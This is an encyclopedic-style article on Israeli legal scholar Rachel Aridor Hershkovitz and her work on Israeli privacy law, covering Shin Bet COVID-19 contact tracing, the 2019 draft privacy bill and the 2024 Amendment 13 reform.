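# Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz: career and work on Israeli privacy and AI policy

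## Education, career and the law she works on

Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz (רחל ארידור הרשקוביץ; some English publications spell the surname Aridor-Hershkovitz or Hershkowitz) is an Israeli legal scholar who works on privacy, cybersecurity and the regulation of new technology. She is a senior researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, a policy research center in Jerusalem. In 2019 she co-wrote a draft for a new Israeli privacy law. She later took part in the parliamentary hearings on Amendment 13, the 2024 reform of the existing law, and has since written about artificial intelligence and smart glasses. She does much of her work jointly, chiefly with Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a senior fellow at the institute.

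### Training and career

Aridor Hershkovitz has a first law degree from the University of Haifa, a master's in intellectual property and antitrust law from New York University, and a doctorate from Haifa's law faculty, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's profile, *Dr. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz*, and the author notes in her publications. Her earliest traceable publication, *Antitrust Law - A Stranger in the Wikinomics World?* (2009), combines the two subjects of her master's. The article, which runs to about eighty pages in an American law journal, discusses the anti-competitive use of digital rights management (the technical locks that publishers put on music, films and software) and of the American statute that protects those locks.

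Her doctoral dissertation was about cybersecurity. According to her Israel Democracy Institute profile, she looked for the best regulatory tools for protecting it, compared the rules in the United States and England, and studied in depth why the state and private companies need to cooperate and how to bring that about. A November 2019 author note in Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler's *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779* mentions only this cooperation, which suggests that it was the core of the project. Neither description includes her conclusions, so they don't show whether she favored binding duties for companies, voluntary arrangements or a mixture.

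The 2019 note is the earliest dated evidence of her post. She was then an attorney, a researcher at the institute and a doctoral candidate. She probably finished the doctorate after July 2020, since an article from that month has "Adv." before her name and "Dr." before her co-author's. The 2019 note also states that "we" began work on the privacy bill in May 2016, but "we" may mean the institution, so this does not prove that she was on the staff that year. The public notes on her career give neither the year she joined nor any earlier employer, which leaves most of the decade after the 2009 article unaccounted for.

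The Israel Democracy Institute describes itself in *About IDI* as an independent, non-partisan center that uses applied research to inform decision makers and to shape policy, legislation and public opinion. Shwartz Altshuler heads its program on democracy in the information age ("digital age" in some translations), which produces the institute's work on privacy, surveillance and technology regulation. The institute lists spyware, employee monitoring, the secondary use of medical data, and lawsuits meant to silence critics among Aridor Hershkovitz's other subjects.

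### A privacy law in two parts

Most of her writing concerns the Privacy Protection Law of 1981. She traces its history in *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* (2026), her study of Amendment 13. The bill that came before the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in 1980 dealt with what lawyers call classic privacy, where one person intrudes on another, for example by going through a neighbor's letters or using a device to eavesdrop on him or follow him. It did not address databases.

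During the hearings, members of the Knesset's Constitution Committee began to worry that the bill ignored computers. The committee appointed a panel of experts under its chair, David Glass, and on the panel's advice added a second part to the bill, with ten sections on databases. The members had fairly modest examples in mind, such as a party's door-to-door survey of voters or the notes a health fund doctor enters about her patients.

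The law now covers two subjects that most countries keep in separate bodies of law. The first part contains a closed list of intrusions and descends from the "right to be let alone", which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defined in 1890 out of distaste for newspaper gossip. The second part governs stored data. As enacted, it required database owners to register their databases and to use the data only for the lawful purpose for which each database existed. It also gave people a right to inspect data about them and have errors corrected.

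Consent is central to the Israeli statute. Its first section forbids infringing another person's privacy without their consent, and the 1980 bill allowed that consent to be implied. In 2007 the Knesset raised the standard to informed consent, which means people must have the information they reasonably need to decide whether to agree. The drafters had in mind the privacy waivers that had become routine on the internet. The same amendment let courts award damages without proof of harm. An earlier amendment, in 1996, dealt mainly with data security, after leaks from databases.

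No substantial amendment followed until August 2024. Members of the Knesset proposed a ban on employers tracking their workers, a duty to report data breaches, a right to be forgotten and special protection for minors, but none of these became law. Aridor Hershkovitz reads the failed bills as a sign that legislators knew the law was out of date, though she adds that nearly every bill addressed a single narrow point. Israel was left with a statute fitted to the technology of 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone and Facebook had about 50 million users. The one real advance in between was a set of data security regulations that took effect in 2018, with duties that grow with the size of a database, the sensitivity of its contents and the number of people with access. These regulations left the larger gap open because they covered how to guard data, not which uses of it are lawful.

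The regulator developed through government decisions rather than through the statute. In 2006 the cabinet created a unit in the Ministry of Justice to supervise and enforce the law, along with the laws on electronic signatures and credit data. The cabinet renamed it the Privacy Protection Authority in 2017 and affirmed its independence in using its legal powers in October 2022. But the authority stayed inside the ministry, an awkward position for a body that has to police government departments as well as private companies.

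### The GDPR and Israel's standing in Europe

While the Israeli law remained unchanged, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. The GDPR differs most sharply from Israeli law in the role of consent. Since 1995, European law had recognized legal bases other than consent for processing personal data, such as a contract or a legal duty. The GDPR kept those bases and made consent harder to rely on. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a company cannot treat silence as agreement. People may also withdraw it at any time, and a company that has no other legal basis must then stop using their data. Aridor Hershkovitz explains that, in practice, organizations should therefore rely on consent sparingly.

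The regulation also widened the rights of data subjects. They can have their data erased in some circumstances or take it to another service, and they are protected against decisions based on automated processing alone. Controllers, the people or bodies that decide why personal data are processed, must now build privacy into their systems from the design stage and report security breaches. When circumstances require it, they must also carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of how planned processing may harm privacy and how to limit the harm. National regulators can impose heavy fines.

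Organizations outside the EU must comply with the GDPR when they handle the data of people in the EU in certain ways. Governments outside the EU also have a reason to follow it. Data can flow freely from the EU to a country if the European Commission finds that the country protects personal data well enough, which is called an adequacy finding. Japan and South Korea both revised their privacy laws in 2020 with adequacy in mind.

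The European Commission recognized Israeli law as adequate in 2011, seven years before the GDPR applied. Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler point out that Europe is Israel's main export market, and that this recognition makes it simple for Israeli companies and research institutes to exchange data with the EU. In 2019 they warned that the Commission was reconsidering its decision and might withdraw it because the two legal systems were growing further apart. This gave technology companies and human rights groups a shared interest in a new law, which the two researchers thought unusual. It also meant that an Israeli decision about surveillance could hurt the country's businesses, and the pandemic led to such a decision within months.

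### Tracing COVID-19 contacts with the Shin Bet

In mid-March 2020 the Israeli government turned to the Shin Bet (also called the General Security Service or the Israel Security Agency in English), the domestic security service, to find people who had been near COVID-19 patients. That July, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler described the system in *How Israel’s COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American research center.

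The Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet the name, identity number and telephone number of each confirmed patient. The Shin Bet then searched for everyone who had been within two meters of that patient for at least 15 minutes in the two weeks before the diagnosis. It used "the Tool", a classified database that had existed for 18 years and that even senior politicians mostly did not know about. The Tool holds metadata on everyone who uses telecommunications in Israel: the phone's location, the calls and text messages it sends and receives, and its browsing history, but not the content of the messages. The Shin Bet sent its results to the ministry, which texted the people it had identified and ordered them into quarantine.

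The government had a serious case for Shin Bet tracing. Human investigators could not question hundreds of patients quickly enough. Patients forget where they have been and cannot name strangers who sat near them on a bus or in a synagogue. A voluntary app would miss about half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis who do not own smartphones. A week after the tracing began, the Health Ministry told a Knesset subcommittee that human investigations had found only a third of the known sources of infection and the Shin Bet had found the rest.

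The two authors answered that this was the wrong comparison because it set the Tool against human investigators and left out other digital methods. They also objected to the secrecy. No court approves the use of the Tool and no independent body monitors it; the Shin Bet reports to the prime minister and the attorney general every quarter, and once a year to a subcommittee that meets in closed session. They feared a precedent for using counterterrorism tools on people who are not suspected of anything, and warned that the EU might decline to renew its recognition of Israeli privacy law.

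The obvious alternative, the Health Ministry's voluntary app Hamagen, was not working well, however. It kept location data on the user's phone. About 1.5 million people installed it, but a third of them later removed it, partly because it made so many mistakes. According to the Brookings article, it needed about 4.5 million users. The article attributes the app's problems to its reliance on satellite positioning, which is imprecise indoors, and to the ministry's lack of interest in promoting it. Both explanations are plausible, but they do not show that a better app would have worked.

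The pair made a fuller proposal in *Digital Contact Tracing and the Coronavirus*, published in August 2020. They argued that governments should not give up digital tracing, because doing so would sacrifice a major advantage against the virus and reinforce the mistaken idea that privacy and innovation are incompatible. They compared countries ranging from China, where a compulsory app calculated a health code that determined who could move around in public, to European states, which asked for consent. South Korea and Taiwan used intrusive tracking but left it to civilian agencies. The pair placed Israel between those two democracies and China.

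They recommended an app that people install by choice. Only civilian agencies with no powers of investigation or enforcement would have access to the data, and only to trace contacts once a user tests positive. They preferred Bluetooth signals to location data because tracing requires knowing who was close to whom and for how long, which Bluetooth can record without recording where the two people were. Phone location data is also poor at distinguishing height, so a person on the third floor of a shopping mall can seem to be standing beside someone on the first. For people without smartphones, they suggested smartcards or wearable devices.

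Some evidence in the same paper counts against the plan. France's app warned only 14 people in its first three weeks, despite 2 million downloads. Apple and Google offered full technical support only to apps that left the data on users' phones, a design that prevents health authorities from knowing who should be in quarantine. The choice was between a tool that reached everyone and one that respected consent but might reach too few people. In *Technology will not save Israel from the coronavirus*, a Jerusalem Post report on the paper, Maayan Jaffe-Hoffman quoted Shwartz Altshuler as saying that technology could not replace testing, tracing or social distancing.

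Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020) based their argument in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies* on figures for the Tool's performance, which were available by the autumn. They reasoned that saving many lives could outweigh the loss of privacy, but that the loss had no justification if the Tool did little on its own. From July to early September 2020, Israel confirmed 96,760 cases, and the Tool alone identified 25,432 of them, about 26%. Over the whole pandemic up to then, the Tool alone had found 30.87% of cases, human investigators alone had found 31.19%, and both had found another 17%.

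The numbers for quarantine were much further apart:

| Basis of the order, July to early September 2020 | People sent into quarantine |
|---|---|
| Shin Bet tracing only | 486,622 |
| Human investigation only | 226,027 |
| Both | 69,620 |
| Other sources | 196,229 |

The Tool sent more than twice as many people into quarantine as human investigators did, for a similar share of the cases. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz concluded that it made far more errors. They cited government figures on successful appeals from early July, which implied that between 17% and 24% of the Tool's orders were wrong. At that rate, tens of thousands of people would have been quarantined unnecessarily.

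The appeals are the stronger evidence. The comparison of totals is rough, since the shares of cases run from the spring and the quarantine orders only from July. Human investigators also find many infections inside families, as the paper notes, and a relative in the same home is much more likely to be infected than a stranger on a bus. Any method that looks for strangers, even an accurate one, would therefore be expected to find fewer infections per order. The Tool also found 25,432 cases that human investigators had missed, which is a substantial number. The figures do support the narrower claim that the Tool was a poor main instrument. The government had relied on it while holding back money for human investigators and testing, and in September the country went into a second lockdown anyway.

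The Supreme Court halted the Shin Bet's contact-tracing program in April 2020 and ruled that it needed a statute. The head of the Shin Bet, Nadav Argaman, asked the cabinet not to make his agency resume the work, but around the start of July the Knesset authorized it again for three weeks, and the tracing continued through the second wave. The government brought it back for the Omicron variant. It stopped five days later for lack of parliamentary support, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Contact Tracing*, a list of the institute's publications on the dispute. Most of the press releases on that list name Shwartz Altshuler as the speaker. Aridor Hershkovitz's documented part in the campaign is the analysis that the two of them signed together.

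## The 2019 draft for a new Israeli privacy law

In November 2019, Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler published the English summary of a draft law to completely replace the 1981 privacy law. The project had started in May 2016 as a joint effort with Haim Ravia, who headed the cyber law group at Pearl Cohen Zedek Latzer Baratz. They convened a group of lawyers, academics and technology experts from the public service, industry and civil society.

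The group first had to decide whether one statute should continue to cover both snooping neighbors and databases, how much of the GDPR to import, and whether Australia, Canada or New Zealand had better rules on some points. Its members also asked what faults had already appeared in the GDPR, and whether a right to be forgotten could work at all if machine-learning systems permanently retain their training data. Some members regarded privacy as the ultimate human right of the digital world, while others worried about innovation and about small firms that could not afford to comply.

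After long hesitation, the drafters kept both subjects in one law, largely for practical reasons. Israeli courts and companies knew the existing structure, and the Knesset might take longer to pass two bills than one. The new law would take effect a year after it passed, which the drafters thought was long enough because organizations that already complied with the GDPR would have little to change.

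### Why privacy deserves protection

The bill's purpose article, meant to guide judges when they interpret the rest, depends on a theory with three parts. The most familiar part is control over one's information. A person decides who may know what about her, may trade the information for something she wants, and may change her mind later. This idea dominates European and Israeli law and is reflected in the rights the GDPR gives data subjects. Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler accept it but don't think it can support a privacy law alone.

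Besides control, the pair include the old right to be left alone, which they apply to homes full of sensors. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa sound and behave like people. The pair cite studies in which people grew close to humanlike machines and answered personal questions they would not have answered for a "mere machine". People therefore let devices into places where they would never let a stranger watch them. The pair expect this to cause anxiety and a loss of curiosity and original thinking. As evidence, they claim that China has no innovation of its own because of its surveillance, but this was a poor example even in 2019.

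The third part is privacy as a precondition for a sound democratic process. A company can combine one person's data with data about many others, use machine learning to profile her personality, and tailor its persuasion to that profile. The pair call this danger an "autonomy trap". They imagine a digital assistant that has scanned a doctor's email about its owner's worrying blood tests and has data showing that she buys three cream cakes every Friday. They ask whether it should suggest skipping the cakes, have her credit card blocked at the bakery, or tell the doctor. They also ask what happens if the bakery or her health insurer works with the company that runs the assistant.

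Political campaigns can use the same techniques. The pair wrote soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which concerned the use of Facebook users' data in election campaigns. They argue that privacy must develop as freedom of expression did, from an individual right into a protection for democracy as a whole. They admit that nobody had yet demonstrated an AI system that could reliably find persuadable people and change their minds. The bill's purpose article mentions democracy and "unfair influence", but none of the provisions in the summary bans a particular kind of political profiling, so a judge would have to interpret the law to reach such a ban.

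### The case against relying on consent

Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler think that requests for consent have become one of the most common ways of "laundering" violations of privacy, because asking permission seems the obvious way to respect privacy when it is understood as control.

Their first objection is that people cannot foresee later uses of their data. Suppose that parents agree to cameras in a preschool to keep the children safe. Video analysis then improves, and someone can use the footage to rank the children by ability and likely success at school, and sort them while they are still very young. However carefully the parents read the consent form, they could not have weighed a use that did not yet exist. Anonymized data create the same problem, because methods for identifying the people in them keep improving.

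People also say they care a great deal about privacy but don't act accordingly, which researchers call the privacy paradox. They give a store their details for a birthday present, and most don't read terms of service even when these are short and in large print. The pair add that this may be rational, since a user may be optimistic or may expect somebody else to bring a class action if things go wrong. Careless clicking therefore does not prove indifference to privacy and is poor evidence of what a person wants.

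Finally, one person's consent can expose others. Someone who joins a social network may hand over their contact list, and someone who tags a photograph reveals who else was there. A person who submits a genetic sample gives away information about relatives, which the police may use to put one of them in prison.

The bill would move responsibility from users to the organizations that process their data. It lists several legal bases for processing, with consent last "in order of appearance and importance". It would define an infringement of privacy as an act that breaks the statute's rules, rather than an act without consent. Data subjects would also have an absolute right to withdraw consent, as they do under the GDPR, and controllers would have to plan for that. The drafters meant the risk of withdrawal to push companies toward the other legal bases and make consent a last resort.

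A drawback is that consent becomes unattractive to companies because people can withdraw it. A company that moves to another legal basis may be able to keep using the data after a customer changes her mind, so customers' protection depends on how strict the other bases are. The pair also write that companies should need consent only for uses that fall outside the legitimate ones. Consent would then govern the uses that most need a firm limit.

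In the preschool example, the bill would prevent the ranking mainly through its rule that data may be used only for the purpose for which they were collected, or a similar one. The preschool collected the data to protect the children, and ranking them is not a similar purpose. But the 1981 law already had a purpose rule, and the bill loosens it by allowing "similar" purposes, to give industry room to adapt. The preschool could also ask the parents to consent to the ranking. For children under 13, the bill adds a duty to obtain a parent's consent, so their protection would depend heavily on a mechanism the two researchers distrust.

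### Birnhack's defense of control

Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, has long defended the view that privacy is control. Birnhack (2008), in *שליטה והסכמה* ("Control and Consent"), argued that privacy serves different purposes in a person's own life, in relationships, in communities and in a democracy, but that control is common to all of them. He thought this view was both the best description of Israeli law and the right ideal for it. In his view, the purpose rule, like consent, expresses control.

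He answers the critics in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026). He argues that they reduce control to a notice and a click, then wrongly infer from the failures of consent that control is the wrong ideal. In his view, a mechanism that works badly does not discredit its aim. He would repair consent and make control continuous. After an organization has collected data, he argues, the law should create "data meeting points" where people can exercise control again, for example by inspecting the data or having errors corrected.

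In *פרטיות ובינה מלאכותית* ("Privacy and Artificial Intelligence"), Birnhack acknowledges that consent does not work online. He cites an estimate that reading websites' privacy policies would take an average of 244 hours a year. He adds that artificial intelligence makes the problem worse, since even developers sometimes cannot say in advance what they will use the data for. This is very close to the preschool argument. He thanks both Ravia and Shwartz Altshuler for their comments on the chapter.

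Birnhack's defense of control succeeds against much of the bill's argument. People decide badly when their data is collected because they do not read the terms or foresee every use, which is a reason to give them later chances to decide. The bill does this through new rights of inspection and deletion, which it places under the heading of strengthening control. Concern for democracy does not require giving up control either, since Birnhack counts democracy among the things that control protects. On these points, the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

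Birnhack has more difficulty with people who are exposed by someone else's data. A man whose cousin has mailed off a DNA sample has never dealt with the company, and he may not know that it holds any information he could inspect. Birnhack replies that control has always placed the individual in relation to others, and he acknowledges that big data ties separate people's information together. But rights that each person must exercise alone offer weak protection when the harm comes from pooled data. Duties that bind companies regardless of what anyone has agreed to would protect people better, so the case for the bill is stronger on this point.

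The bill would give companies more duties and individuals more rights. Other scholars would go further in one direction or the other. Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University, whom Justin Hendrix interviewed in *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (2024), would shift the focus from individual control to substantive obligations on companies. Stav Zeitouni, in *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, accepts that consent has serious flaws but argues that people need a sense of control for their autonomy and identity.

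### Rights, duties and enforcement

Much of the detail follows the GDPR. "Personal information" would cover any data about a person who could be identified with reasonable effort, whereas the old law listed particular types. Data subjects could learn where an organization got their data, why it was processing the data and who received it. They could also move their data to another service, or have it deleted after withdrawing consent or if the processing was unlawful. Controllers would have duties similar to those in the GDPR on system design, security breaches and impact assessments, and companies that process data would appoint a privacy officer. The law would also apply to foreign companies that process the data of people in Israel.

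In return, organizations would no longer have to register their databases. The two researchers said this duty was largely ignored in practice and placed an unreasonable burden on almost anyone with a customer list.

The bill is looser on consent than the GDPR because it adds that consent must be free but still allows it to be implied, an odd choice for drafters so suspicious of consent.

The bill also departs from the GDPR by permitting fully automated decisions, which the GDPR restricts. It would instead give people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affected one of their legal rights or duties. This right would apply even if the processing was only mainly automatic, so a company could not avoid it by having an employee approve the system's decision. The rule would therefore cover more decisions than the GDPR's but give the people affected less protection. Birnhack points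 out that even the explanation may be of limited use, because the operators of an AI system often cannot explain its logic themselves and most people would struggle to follow a technical account.

The draft would make the Privacy Protection Authority independent of the Ministry of Justice, with its own budget and hiring, like Israel's Antitrust Authority. The drafters adapted the authority's new enforcement powers from an early version of Amendment 13 that was already before the Knesset. They also provided for cooperation with foreign regulators, a right to appeal the authority's decisions in court, and harsher sanctions when the victims were minors, elderly or helpless.

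The 1981 law exempts the security services from liability for reasonable infringements of privacy in the course of their duties, and the bill would abolish this exemption. One reason was that a Basic Law, which has constitutional status in Israel, has protected privacy since 1992 and limited how the state may infringe it. The other was that the European Commission considers security agencies' use of personal data when it assesses whether a foreign country's data protection is adequate. It does so even though the GDPR does not regulate those agencies, as Aridor Hershkovitz (2019) explained in *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות, התשע"ט-2019*, a supplement to the bill. The bill left what the agencies could do instead to a separate statute.

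### Gilad Kariv's bill

Aridor Hershkovitz writes that the 2019 draft was a main basis for a private member's bill by Knesset member Gilad Kariv in 2022. Kariv tabled the bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות (תיקון)* (2022) ("Privacy Protection Bill (Amendment)"), on January 31, 2022. Its explanatory notes support her account, as they end with the statement that the Israel Democracy Institute helped to draft the bill.

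Kariv proposed amending the 1981 law rather than replacing it. The government had its own bill at the time, mainly about supervision and enforcement. Kariv objected in his notes that stronger enforcement could not protect privacy well enough while the substantive rules stayed weak. He also repeated the reasoning about withdrawal, but cautiously, writing that one may "assume and hope" that it will lead controllers to consider other legal bases first. Neither text offers evidence that companies would respond this way.

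Consent comes first in Kariv's list of legal bases, ahead of contracts and legitimate interests. A company could rely on a legitimate interest only if it outweighed the person's privacy, the person could reasonably have expected the infringement, and the infringement was proportionate. For sensitive data, the company would also need the person's express consent. A legal duty became a defense instead of a legal basis, so that data subjects would not bear the burden of proof.

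Kariv also included a right to object, which the 2019 summary does not list. People could object to some kinds of processing because of their personal, financial, medical or mental circumstances, and the company would have to stop unless it could show that the infringement was proportionate. This would partly make up for the loss of protection when companies stop relying on consent, since people would keep some say over data they never agreed to hand over.

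He kept the right to an explanation of automated decisions. His notes include the example of an employer who hires with an algorithm that uses only applicants' demographic data. He bases the right on human dignity, not on privacy, and explains that a full ban on automated decisions would force companies to keep people in processes that technology could handle alone.

The bill did not become law. Kariv reintroduced it in the next Knesset, but the reform that passed in 2024 came from the government's bills.

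## Amendment 13: the hearings and her 2026 assessment

The reform that did pass began in 2011 as a government bill to strengthen the privacy regulator's enforcement powers, as an expert committee had recommended in 2007. At a hearing in June 2012 David Rotem, then chair of the Constitution Committee, said he would rather have all the changes in one code. He also told the Ministry of Justice that it had a talent for dragging out legislation for years. The Knesset dissolved that October and the bill lapsed, as did a nearly identical one in 2018. In January 2022 the government combined the new powers with a plan to cut back database registration. The committee, by then chaired by Simcha Rothman, took up this version in December 2023.

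The hearings lasted about eight months, and Aridor Hershkovitz writes that she attended nearly all of them. She describes the government's bill as rather thin. The committee added provisions for privacy officers, a new form of damages and more time to sue, and the Knesset passed the expanded bill on August 5, 2024. It took effect a year later.

| Subject | Before Amendment 13 | After |
|---|---|---|
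| Personal data | Listed types, such as health, finances and beliefs | Any data about a person whom someone could identify with reasonable effort |
| Registering databases | All databases on more than 10,000 people, and many smaller ones | Public bodies, and data brokers with data on more than 10,000 people |
| Notifying the regulator | No such duty | Databases of especially sensitive data on 100,000 people or more that need no registration |
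| Privacy officers | No such duty | Public bodies and their contractors, data brokers, and organizations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |
| Damages without proof of harm | Only for intrusions on privacy | Also for breaches of some data duties, up to 10,000 shekels each |
| Time limit for suing | Two years | Seven years, as in ordinary civil claims |

The regulator can also impose much heavier fines. In *Charting its own path*, Dan Or-Hof, a privacy lawyer who also spoke at the hearings, puts the maximum at 5% of annual turnover.

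### Three gates

Aridor Hershkovitz compares the law's coverage to passing through three gates. A company must comply only if it handles personal data, keeps the data in a "database" and has a role to which the law attaches duties. Amendment 13 kept all three conditions and broadened each one.

She uses an example from European guidance to show how far the new definition of personal data may reach. A transport company keeps records of the graffiti on its vehicles, including each vandal's distinctive tag. A tag doesn't identify anyone by itself, but the records count as personal data from the start because the company keeps them in the hope of catching the vandals.

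A database is now any digitally processed collection of personal data, except one kept for personal use. The definition also excludes lists of up to 100,000 people that contain only names, addresses and contact details, as long as the owner has no other data about the same people. The committee wanted to spare small businesses such as neighborhood grocers, and thought the exception for contact lists would encourage them to collect less data. The regulator replied that an email address alone can reveal someone's profession or beliefs, and that criminals use contact lists for phishing.

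Aridor Hershkovitz's position here is closer to the regulator's, since the law does not require the owner of an exempt list to secure it. She cites a scam from the summer of 2025, in which customers of the travel site Booking lost thousands of shekels after receiving convincing messages about a problem with their reservations. The example is not ideal, because an exempt list could not include reservations. She concedes that few businesses will qualify for the exemption, as most also keep orders or invoices.

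The last issue is how the law defines a controller. Besides controllers, the law covers "holders", outside parties that process data for a controller, like a firm that runs another company's payroll. The GDPR defines a controller as whoever decides both the purposes and the means of processing. Israeli officials left out the means because contractors usually choose them, and because a company could otherwise blame its contractor for a violation. Aridor Hershkovitz worries that this broader definition will cover parties with no real control over the data. She suggests checking the regulator's annual reports for signs of this and adopting the GDPR's definition if they appear.

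### Her part in the hearings

The record of her remarks comes from her own footnotes to the committee's minutes. In December 2023 she was among those who questioned the bill's definition of a holder, which required a contract with the controller. One question was whether a firm that had received a username and password but had not yet accessed the data would already be a holder. The committee dropped the contract requirement.

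Her clearest influence on the statute was on the purpose rule. The government wanted to ban using data for any purpose other than the one for which a person had given it. Committee members asked how this would apply to data that nobody had "given", such as posts scraped from websites or notes about passers-by in a town square. In March 2024 Aridor Hershkovitz suggested dropping the clause and relying on the older purpose rules. The ministry dropped it and in June proposed a rule limiting each use to the purpose for which the database "was set up". Critics objected that nobody could say when a database is set up, and that its owner could change the purpose at will.

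She then proposed a link to a document that the data security regulations already required, in which a controller states each database's purpose. The law now forbids processing personal data except for the purpose lawfully set for the database, and she reads this wording as making that link. She admits that such a rule is procedural. It holds a company to a description of its activities that the company itself writes.

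On February 6, 2024, she pointed out that the bill would have let the regulator keep sample data for three years to complete an inspection, while an ordinary person had only two years to sue. One lawyer opposed a longer period because the meaning of the law was so uncertain. The lawyer argued that the regulator and the courts could change their interpretation over seven years, which would make it hard for companies to plan. Rothman did not think this justified giving the victim of a privacy violation less time than the victim of medical negligence, and the committee abolished the special two-year limit. The lawyer's objection still deserves some weight, and much of the evidence for it is in her own paper.

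She also helped prepare the rules on privacy officers. The ministry had intended to leave these for a later reform, but the committee insisted on including them. Officials, private lawyers and academics, including Aridor Hershkovitz, then met online several times to work on a draft. The ministry and the regulator had assumed the new privacy officer would replace the existing data security officer, but the other participants persuaded them to keep both. She considers these meetings a model for making regulation.

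The committee still rewrote the draft. The draft relied on fixed thresholds, such as holding sensitive data on 200,000 people, which could have required an officer where there was little risk. The final version adds open-ended tests from the GDPR, for example whether a company's main business requires systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. Since the regulator would interpret these tests, the committee decided not to fine private companies, other than data brokers, for failing to appoint an officer. Having one can instead reduce other fines by 10%.

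### Wider coverage, old rules

Her central claim is that Amendment 13 widened what the law covers without rewriting the rules on which uses of data are allowed. Israeli law still has no general list of legal bases. A company needs informed consent only if its use of data amounts to one of the infringements listed in the law, and no statute authorizes the use and no defense applies. That list was written in 1981, mostly with eavesdroppers and prying neighbors in mind, but courts have read it broadly, so few uses are clearly outside it. This arrangement mattered less when the regulator had weak powers and the definition of personal data was narrow.

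Specialists state the basic rule on consent differently. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Israeli chapter comes from Or-Hof's firm, states that processing personal data without informed consent violates the law. Aridor Hershkovitz, writing in the same month, limits the requirement to processing that infringes privacy. A practical guide has to simplify, and cautious companies will ask for consent anyway, but they would be relying on a mechanism that she and Shwartz Altshuler criticized in 2019.

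She gives the example of a customer who calls a company, hears that it records calls for quality control and to improve its service, and stays on the line. The statute doesn't make clear whether the customer has given informed consent to everything an AI system learns about them during the call, so the regulator would have to decide.

The new notice rules create another odd result, this time for employers. A company that asks people for data must now tell them what will happen if they refuse. Employees usually have no legal duty to provide their data, so the employer's notice has to present this as a choice and describe the consequences of saying no. Yet Israeli law gives little weight to an employee's consent, because the employer has so much more power. If the law offered a legal basis other than consent, the employer would not need to pretend that employees had a choice.

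During the hearings, the regulator asked for the power to order the registration of exempt databases, which would have let it give companies instructions without opening enforcement proceedings. Rothman objected that this would let the regulator stop a company's work without finding a violation, and the committee refused. Aridor Hershkovitz thinks the committee was right. She also sees the request as a sign of the regulator's predicament, since it has to tell companies how to behave without clear rules to cite.

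The committee tried to limit the problem with procedural safeguards. If the regulator believes a company is using unlawfully collected data, it must hear the company and order it to stop before fining it. The company can appeal, and can ask the regulator in advance for an opinion on whether a database is lawful. Under a new procedure for serious violations, the regulator must ask a court to order a halt to processing or the deletion of a database, and the judge must consider the harm to free expression. The court's role also addresses the committee's fear that an authority inside the Ministry of Justice would be too weak to confront other parts of the government. These safeguards protect companies from sudden fines, but the advance opinions still come from the regulator, which must interpret the same vague statute.

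The law's defenses are also flawed because they cover the listed infringements but not breaches of other duties. Aridor Hershkovitz points out that a journalist who follows someone may have a defense, while one who collects information less intrusively but fails to give notice may not. But the duty to give notice arises only when someone approaches a person for data, and the journalist in her example never does, so the anomaly is narrower than she suggests.

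### The dispute over reform in stages

The Ministry of Justice knowingly left the gap. In 2020 it promised a further draft "in the coming months" on legal bases, data subjects' rights and controllers' duties. It said these topics needed a delicate balance between competing interests, and it did not want to delay urgent proposals that were ready. At the hearings, its representatives added that Amendment 13 created no new prohibitions on processing. The regulator could already refuse to register an unlawful database, and the reform only separated the question of lawfulness from registration. The regulator wanted enforcement powers quickly, even under a deficient law.

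This approach has some merit. Two enforcement bills had already lapsed when the Knesset dissolved, Kariv's broader proposal had failed, and a larger bill would have taken longer. European pressure had also eased. Israel adopted special regulations in 2023 to keep its adequacy status (Dvash, *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law*, 2024). The European Commission reaffirmed that status in January 2024, seven months before Amendment 13 passed, so the loss that Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler had feared did not happen.

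The regulations gave people wider rights over data from Europe, and Dvash explains that these rights extend to everyone in a database that contains such data. An Israeli customer may therefore have more rights if a company stores her details alongside those of Europeans.

Aridor Hershkovitz replies in part that the next stage, which officials at the hearings called "Amendment 15", has not come. Dvash reported in October 2024 that drafting was well advanced and that the amendment would appear soon. In March 2026 Aridor Hershkovitz wrote with regret that the ministry had still not published a comprehensive draft.

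Her more important objection, which would apply even if the ministry had kept to its timetable, is that wider definitions and stronger powers change the effect of the old provisions. A vague rule does limited harm when the regulator mainly uses it to guide companies that apply for registration, but it does more harm when breaking it can lead to large fines. The ministry was right that it had added few prohibitions, but this does not answer her objection about the existing provisions.

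### What she would change

Aridor Hershkovitz mainly wants the law to add the missing legal bases for processing data. These would let companies process data for ordinary purposes without interpreting consent too broadly, and would give the regulator a standard to enforce. She also wants a clearer division of duties between controllers and holders. Neither the purpose rule nor the duty to give notice specifies whether the controller or the holder is responsible, so both may be liable.

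She would remove the term "database" from the law. She argues that organizations combine data in whatever way suits their work and define separate databases only because the law requires it. The EU, Australia, Singapore and California do not make coverage depend on the term. Some fines also depend on the size of the database, which gives companies a reason to arrange their data to reduce them. If the term stays, she thinks the Knesset should reconsider the exception for contact lists, since 100,000 people is a high limit for a rule meant to help small shops.

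Whether a company must appoint a data security officer can depend on how it divides its data. Public bodies, banks, insurers and credit-rating companies must appoint one, as must anyone who controls or holds five databases that are subject to registration or notification. A private genetic testing company with a single database on 600,000 people would have to notify the regulator but would not need a security officer. A data broker with five databases of 10,001 people each would need one, although it would have only 50,005 records, about a twelfth as many. If the testing company split its records into five databases of 120,000, it would need an officer too, although the risk to its customers would be the same. It would have to follow the data security regulations in either case.

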